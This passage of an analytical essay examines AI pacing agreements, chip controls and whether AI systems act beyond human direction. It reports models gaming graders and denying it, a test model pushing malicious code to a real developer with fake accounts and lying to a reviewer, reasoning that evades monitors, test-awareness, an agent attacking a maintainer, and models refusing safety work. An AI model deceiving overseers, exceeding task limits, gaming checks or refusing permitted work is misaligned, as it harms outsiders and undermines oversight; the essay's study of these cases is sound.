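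Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could bar companies from going below a set level without proof of their safeguards.

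Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He objected that companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing the number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his examples, with scores on an index of general capability:

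| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects companies under such a limit to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. Navies similarly turned to cruisers after the Washington treaty. He would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He accepts the idea of a limit but objects to the measure, so the two companies are closer to an agreement than they were in August.

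The harder problem is knowing whether a rival has kept its word. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic had told investors about a delay and could face legal trouble if that statement were false. This gives rivals some assurance, but much less than they would need before stopping their own work.

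*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside research organisation METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Rivalry between developers thus made verification harder as well as more necessary. An inspector could avoid some of the difficulty by reporting only whether a company had kept to a limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams.

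American companies often say they cannot slow down because Chinese ones would overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Because they rely partly on American work, they would lose some of their speed if American companies slowed down. These estimates are rough, and a long enough pause would still let Chinese developers catch up, but a short one may shrink the American lead less than the companies fear.

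### A lawsuit, a bill and a licence

American law can make restraint harder for companies that want it. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, whereas Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption, and most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. The law therefore requires some of the rivalry that supposedly makes refusal impossible, and Congress could change that law.

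Congress could also prohibit the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December, when Sanders again called for a pause and a ban. By then, Casar had named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill passed, its ban on superintelligence would not yet count as refusing a technology that works, because nobody has shown that such a system works. The pause would be a more informative test of whether a society can refuse one, because it would affect a technology that companies already sell.

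The rule on AI chips that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' access to the technology, not the United States' own. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which had been using Nvidia's chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

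The rule is not a refusal of AI, since American companies can still buy the same chips. The officials who wrote it have treated AI as an advantage worth keeping from a rival, much as the adoption claim would predict. But the rule also shows that governments can put real limits on the material that AI needs. Officials may find it easier to track large shipments of chips than to learn what a company is training, and records of those shipments could help verify a future agreement. However, China is unlikely to agree to that if it thinks the records are meant to keep it behind.

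### How long a refusal has to last

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months, which is too short to tell a refusal from a delay. Suppose the adoption claim is true and every refusal has a 20 per cent chance of collapsing each year. The chance that a refusal lasts two months is then 0.8^(1/6), or about 96 per cent. A permanent refusal would certainly last that long, so a pause that holds for two months is almost no evidence of which kind it is. Over twenty years the chance falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, so a refusal still in place then is good evidence against the claim.

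The 20 per cent figure is only an assumption, and a ban may become safer as the industry that wanted the technology disappears. Austria is also easy to pick out in hindsight from the many countries that might have kept their reactors off. But the same arithmetic applies to pauses that end. OpenAI resumed work because it had always planned to, which does not show that refusal was impossible. Even a country that had banned systems like ChatGPT on the day it appeared in November 2022 would have held out for only four years by now.

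## Whether AI systems act beyond human direction

A government that wanted to ban systems like ChatGPT would have to ask whether they do only what people tell them to do. Nobody needed to ask this about a power loom or a battleship, which had no aims. The action claim holds that particular machines act on aims or choices that no person set or supervises, and it was not true of earlier machines. In 1960 two Americans argued in the journal *Science* about whether it could ever be true of computers.

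### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener argued in May 1960 that machines that learn can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them dangerous as well as useful. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had already written such a program, which played draughts. It scored positions with a formula, adjusted the formula as it gained experience, and after about ten hours of play was better at the game than Samuel.

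Wiener thought speed made the danger worse. A machine may finish acting before anyone has the information to stop it, so people should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." He mentioned W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for 200 pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Similarly, he thought a machine that had learned to win war games on points might pursue points at the cost of the country's survival.

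Samuel replied in September that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He held that the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He allowed that programs might one day change their own rules, and that one machine might design a better one, but only after somebody had instructed it how to proceed. He argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will was an illusion.

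Samuel's argument works against a warning Wiener wrote in 1949. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, quotes Wiener as saying that the genii will not willingly go back in the bottle, and that people have no reason to expect them to be friendly. But Wiener's 1960 argument does not need a machine with a will, since the couple in the story got exactly what they asked for. Samuel also used "put in" loosely. A programmer puts in mistakes as well as intentions, so Samuel showed only that a machine's behaviour has human causes, not that it carries out human wishes.

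### Means, intermediate aims and final aims

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, to book a cheap flight. The agent chooses means when it picks a website to search. It forms an intermediate aim if it finds that a colleague's account gets a discount and tries to get into that account. It would set a final aim if it dropped the flight and pursued something unrelated to any request. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are intermediate aims, and he assumed that the programmer's rules would keep them harmless.

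In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) use a three-level scale of autonomy. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that people set, one at the middle level adapts to changes around it, and one at the highest level develops its own objectives. They call an AI system fully autonomous if it is at the highest level and has no responsible human oversight. The scale does not separately classify intermediate aims, although an agent can do a great deal of damage by acting on such aims while faithfully pursuing the objective it was given.

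Adewumi and colleagues think models have already modified their goals, and cite tests that Alexander Meinke and others published in 2024. But in most of those tests, the researchers wrote a goal into the model's instructions, and the model schemed to protect it. This is evidence that models can persist in a goal and deceive people, but hardly evidence that they choose new final goals.

A milder case comes from early tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A user asked it to rewrite some code, which required deleting files, but forgot to provide a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that such behaviour was an attempt to complete the user's task by unwanted means, rather than to pursue an unrelated hidden goal.

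### How training produces behaviour nobody wanted

Samuel wrote most of his program's rules himself, whereas today's developers write hardly any of the rules a language model follows. They adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well, and then use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work. This training makes whatever led to a high score more likely, whether the model solved the problem or got the score some other way.

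Suppose a company is training a model to write programs, and a grader checks whether each program passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 40 per cent of the time. At first, the model cheats in one attempt in a hundred by recognising the tests and returning the expected answers, which always works. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows by a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5, per round. The ratio rises from 1:99 to roughly even after five rounds, and after ten rounds the model cheats in about 99 per cent of attempts, although nobody at the company intended this.

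The developers can respond with a better grader. If it catches and fails a share d of the cheats, the growth factor becomes (1 − d)/0.4, so cheating declines once the grader catches more than 60 per cent. On harder tasks, where honest attempts pass only 10 per cent of the time, the grader has to catch more than 90 per cent, so cheating is more likely to spread. Real training is more complicated, but cheating is common in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that British government testers gave hacking tasks to five leading models, all of which cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

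Autonomy in Ellul's sense requires none of this, and a society could have it using only paper files. Heystee uses Ellul to argue that people who fear rogue AI have overlooked a loss of control that has already happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the planet into a paperclip factory because its makers told it to produce paperclips. In Heystee's view, modern society already pursues inhuman ends in this way, because it organises itself for maximum efficiency regardless of what people want.

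The comparison is useful, but efficiency cannot serve as the goal in place of paperclips, because people still have to decide what to be efficient at. The remedies also differ. Switching off a misbehaving model stops its actions but does not change the office that bought it or the targets it was meant to meet. A perfectly obedient AI might worsen the problem Ellul described, since it would help every organisation pursue its targets more efficiently.

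### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff left the models connected to the internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

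In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model then chose a software project whose developer had no connection to the exercise, submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer objected, the model claimed it had made an honest mistake, pretended to fix the code and tried to put the malicious part back. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, but a general security alarm alerted staff, who stopped all the runs within an hour.

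AISI set the final aim of finding the data, but nobody told Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a stranger's project or to deceive anyone, and nobody was checking while it did so. The action claim therefore holds in this incident for intermediate aims. However, this is a small sample from unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

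Some of the tasks were also faulty because their instructions forbade using the network that the intended solution required. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. The faults made misconduct more likely but cannot explain all of it, since the model also broke out of its task in some runs where it had everything it needed to succeed.

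### What the model did when it knew more

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 clarifications indicating that the developer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation that could not affect anyone. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would do harm.

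With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

Lack of information therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The explicit ban reduced attacks from 100 to 12 per cent, far more than any evidence of harm did, which suggests that the model responded much more to orders than to facts about other people. Even 12 per cent is high after such a clear order. But the researchers put the ban in the summary, whereas a user would normally state such limits in the original instructions.

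Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real and examined its reasons. In some answers it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it that June. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task. This explanation would fit the grader example, but the researchers lacked detailed information about Anthropic's training and describe their evidence for it as indirect.

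Such reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that read it to check on a model. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said its normal systems would have flagged the AISI incident immediately. But in a separate incident at Anthropic, one of its monitors would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

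To see how common the behaviour was, AISI built 100 other simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attempting it |
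|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles may go further once it is better at overcoming them. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret because the model correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

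Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5. The company suggests that improved training may have helped, but UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered whether its alignment was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it receives. Anthropic's own experiment does confirm that models differ. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

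All of these results come from hacking exercises, but there is at least one similar case from ordinary use, which Anthropic treats as a warning sign. After a volunteer who helped maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One case is little evidence of how often agents do such things, but it makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as a product of AISI's methods.

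### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra also concern everyday work. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. It did worse on the two tests of whether it mentioned obstacles, such as a missing file, but OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, make these omissions much less common.

An AI agent can leave something out without having any aim, but the omission weakens supervision. If a manager asks for the year's sales and the agent does not mention that it could not open the file for March, she may approve a total that is too low without being able to check it.

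The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further findings from the system card, OpenAI's account of the model's abilities and risks. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The ability to evade a monitor is not evidence that a model tries to do so in ordinary use. But if a model can tell when it is being tested, its good results in tests are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. AISI's figure of 32 per cent does not settle this, because it is for GPT-6 Astra and comes from different tests than OpenAI's.

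### AI that helps to build AI

AI models now do some of the research that leads to better AI models, which makes them the most literal case so far of what Ellul called self-augmentation. Petrol engines, by contrast, helped people make better petrol engines only by running machinery and moving parts. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

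Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. A model may rate work by a model of the same family too generously, and the distinction between leading and assisting is partly a matter of definition. A constant bias would not explain such a steep rise, however, so the trend is more credible than the exact figure. Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line.

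The share of research work that Claude does differs from the speedup it produces. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of work, done one step after another, and Claude does 26 days' worth instantly. People still need 74 days for the rest, so the project goes 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude did 90 days' worth, the project would go ten times as fast. Skipping a five-day safety review would shorten the 74 remaining days by about 7 per cent but would cut ten remaining days by half, so dropping human checks becomes more tempting as AI does more of the work.

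Ellul's definition also requires that no decision guides the growth. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people still choose research projects, pay for computing power and decide what to release. Samuel allowed that a machine could design a better one, but only if somebody instructed it to, and that condition still holds. The condition would mean much less if the instructed models began to shape their successors in ways nobody wanted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for one form of this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, checking whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases, although two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety work. Both were older than the models Anthropic was using by August 2026, so the result gives only limited reassurance about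 the newer models.

### How much the sceptics explain

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist in Berlin, argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025) that AI systems do not act. He says that acting requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a conscious decision. In his view, AI systems have their goals and rules set from outside, and any unexpected behaviour comes from complex randomness or error. He considers what engineers call autonomy to be only greater flexibility in how a system reaches its goals, so he would rename autonomous driving "automated driving". He fears that talk of independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and use these systems.

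The sceptical view explains much of the AISI incident. The institute asked the models to hack, allowed internet access, switched off the filters and sometimes set a task that nobody could complete within the rules. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* makes the same point, that agents in a hacking test "were doing what was asked of them", though it still finds the result alarming. In another incident, according to Anthropic, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The sceptical view also fits Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview had no hidden goal, and the fact that extra instructions reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions.

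It does not explain why Mythos 5 attacked in three runs after its summary had forbidden it to. Randomness also does not explain why the model continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, or why its invalid arguments all favoured the same conclusion. These could still be errors, but they are systematic and serve an aim. Transformer reports that Anthropic's researchers found internal representations of concealment and strategic manipulation in Mythos Preview while it was covering up a forbidden change to a file. These representations do not show that the model was conscious, but the action claim does not require consciousness.

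Rehak is more convincing about responsibility. An owner who leaves the gate open is responsible when her guard dog bites the postman, even though she never chose him as a target. AISI likewise accepted that its decisions about internet access and monitoring had contributed to the incident, and it has since tightened both.

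## Whether people keep control of institutions that run on AI

The AI Security Institute could tighten its rules after Mythos 5's attacks because its staff noticed an alarm, understood it and had the authority to stop the runs. If AI systems did most of the work in companies and ministries, people there might lose the ability to notice, understand and stop what goes wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that this could happen throughout society. Its argument also appeared as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025).

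### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why institutions serve people, however imperfectly. People influence institutions openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions cannot run without them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, as obedient machines would have, and the coup collapsed within three days.

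In the economy, employers who can get work done more cheaply with AI hire fewer people, which leaves workers with less to spend. Managers also leave more decisions to AI, because a firm that waits for a person to decide may lose business to one that does not. In culture, ideas used to spread only through human minds, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write and pass on such ideas without anyone believing them. In politics, a state that taxes AI companies instead of wages, and runs its offices and police with AI, has less reason to care what its citizens want.

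If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a strike that halves wages for a year costs it 40 per cent of its revenue. If those taxes supply only 20 per cent, the same strike costs it 10 per cent, and ministers can wait for the strikers to give up.

Each loss also makes the others harder to repair. Voters could tax the AI companies and share out the money, but the companies could pay for a campaign against the tax, and voters might get most of their news from the companies' own systems. Consumers could boycott the companies, but a boycott by people without incomes would have little effect because they already buy little.

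People can lose control of institutions that run on AI even if no AI system rebels. Suppose a bank's AI lends where profits are highest, a ministry's AI settles complaints as cheaply as it can, and a news app's AI picks stories that keep people reading. Small farms lose their loans, no minister hears the farmers' complaints, and people in the towns never read about the problem. Each system has done what its owner wanted, so an inspector who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

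The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people will lose power once they are no longer needed. Pensioners have no work to withhold, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that its state still needs workers and soldiers. Votes also count only if officials and police act on the result. The argument is therefore much stronger if AI replaces people in nearly every role, including law enforcement, than if it replaces them only in some.

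### From Winner to selection among AI systems

Winner's five patterns would fit an AI company as well as they fitted a railway. The company could control its markets, influence its regulators, look for new missions, create needs and warn of crises. But the railway depended on crews who could strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that organisations might lose this dependence on people. Their argument also differs from reverse adaptation because it doesn't require people's wishes to change. People could go on wanting the same things but have no means of getting them. The argument therefore supports the adaptation claim about institutions' aims, but not about people's.

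Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep the ones that do well. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that replace people, deceive them and hold on to power. For example, a customer-service system that makes subscriptions hard to cancel brings in more money than an honest one, so its owner can buy more copies of it, even if no manager asked for it to behave this way.

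But people also select which traits spread. Dog breeders turned a dangerous predator into a family pet, and a regulator can ban the subscription trick. The danger is greatest when buyers and regulators cannot see the trait that is spreading. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on AI systems having bad traits, so it is harder to answer with better training.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, although history is full of conflict over technology. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as forecasts, since people rarely lose their livelihoods without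 protest. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about why protest works, it will work best while employers still need the protesters' labour.

Other critics doubt that AI will transform institutions so completely. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in an essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), mock writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions. This criticism does not apply to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the institutions to survive and even become more efficient, but to stop serving people.

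### The case that AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but left people in charge. They reject technological determinism and the idea that AI itself helps decide its own future.

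They distinguish inventing AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Those figures are now old, and adoption can be much faster, as it has been among Anthropic's own programmers, though an AI company is not a typical employer.

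Narayanan and Kapoor also think organisations can build control into their use of AI. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and systems with access only to what they need. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because the approval would either become a formality or make the firm lose to a less careful rival. They predict that this kind of control will make up more and more of human work, and that the market will mostly reward it, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's driverless unit.

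The example is good evidence about AI that fails its owner, since a crash costs the company money. It is weaker evidence about AI that serves its owner but harms other people, like the bank's system that cuts off small farms. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation where firms can leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety. However, they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, and an army that no longer needs soldiers is among the most worrying possibilities in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

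They have kept to their view since. The release of GPT-5 in 2025 disappointed many people and won the essay new readers. In a guide to the thesis, they wrote that anyone who changed sides because of that disappointment might have misunderstood it. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework would hold unless there was a break with the past, such as AI that builds better AI. He thought the reorganisation of work would take decades and had barely started, even in software.

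He also reported that AI models' accuracy had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70 per cent accurate might do the same seven tasks in ten perfectly every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any of the ten. An employer can safely automate work only in the first case. Narayanan expects workers to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, he said AI would do any task that people can specify precisely, leaving them the work that nobody can specify in advance.

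Narayanan said in the keynote that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. Two months later, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. A large number of AI agents had found it together. This weakens his claim about creativity more than his claim about institutions, because a hospital's procedures do not change as soon as a model improves.

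The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replied that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't refute the argument. A better reply is that Kulveit and colleagues also expect gradual change. People who lost control gradually over 40 years would still have lost it, although they would have had more chances to notice and resist. The comparison with a crane is also doubtful, because a crane cannot deceive its operator about what it is lifting. Prospect quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that researchers were already catching AI systems in lies.

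### Teams in which safety is nobody's job

Audits and cut-offs work only if someone makes sure they are used. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 found that groups of AI agents can leave such jobs undone, even when no agent intends harm.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked a single agent and a team of nine copies of the same model to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars a patient on average. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message one another.

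Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500, so no program could both catch 27 of the cases and keep to the budget. Catching 27 would cost at least 1,445 dollars a patient, while keeping to the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half the cases. According to the agents' instructions, a missed case was fatal.

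With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent therefore don't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

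Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to the others. The coders kept to their own parts, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix it once they knew. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only about 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This result is a correlation, and in the news job the same behaviours consistently helped to explain the gap for only one model.

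Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program, and one coder was responsible for meeting them and had permission to change anybody's code. In another test, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised a team's ethics scores above those of a single agent.

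In the other study, *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen built 77 simulated scenarios in which people had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared teams of agents, in which each agent served a different person and could message the others, with a single agent that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

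| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Higher at every team size |
| Queue for approving code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

Larger teams often did less. When the number of agents sharing a budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams often had the information they needed but did not act on it. In 80 per cent of the cases where the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls and the team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

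Different remedies worked in different settings. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, and stricter booking instructions helped at the clinic. In the fourth setting, where agents placed group orders, putting a lead in charge of the checkout made almost no difference. The agent placing the order had often not yet seen a message about what somebody wanted. When the researchers blocked the checkout until that agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without the block.

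### From simulated clinics to real ones

Human groups fail in this way too. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and experiments showing that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. In their own study, they tested only Claude models, deliberately gave them conflicting goals, and treated the single agent's choice as the right one. In a real hospital, a manager might notice the conflict and ask for more money, and the families of dead patients could sue. Such pressures could make real institutions safer than the simulated ones.

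Other differences could make them more dangerous. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas human staff make different ones. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents chose routes after the same warning about other drivers. Of the 240 people, 129 had average journeys of less than an hour, but none of the agents did. The agents tended to react to the warning in the same way, which works badly when the best road is the one others avoid.

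Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI tool for detecting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. People could discover the failure because doctors were still diagnosing sepsis themselves, and their diagnoses could be compared with the tool's. If doctors had stopped, hospitals would have found the failure much harder to detect.

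The remedies in both studies were fairly simple, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can build control into how AI is used. But the researchers wanted safe, fair results and had the power to appoint a lead or block a checkout. Neither study tested the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which an institution's leaders no longer have a reason to take such steps.

### One researcher's resignation

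Mrinank Sharma led a safety team at Anthropic until February 2026, when he published a resignation letter that drew more than 15 million views. According to Aleteia, he wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions and that people there faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Aleteia draws on Ellul and Heidegger to interpret the letter as an insider's account of a technology escaping its makers' control.

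The letter is good evidence that someone in a position to know felt this pressure, but it doesn't show where the pressure came from. Ellul would blame technique, Marx would blame competition for profit, and Melman would look for the managers responsible. Sharma's departure also fits Ellul's view that individuals can act freely without changing the whole system, but any resignation would fit that view unless the company changed course.

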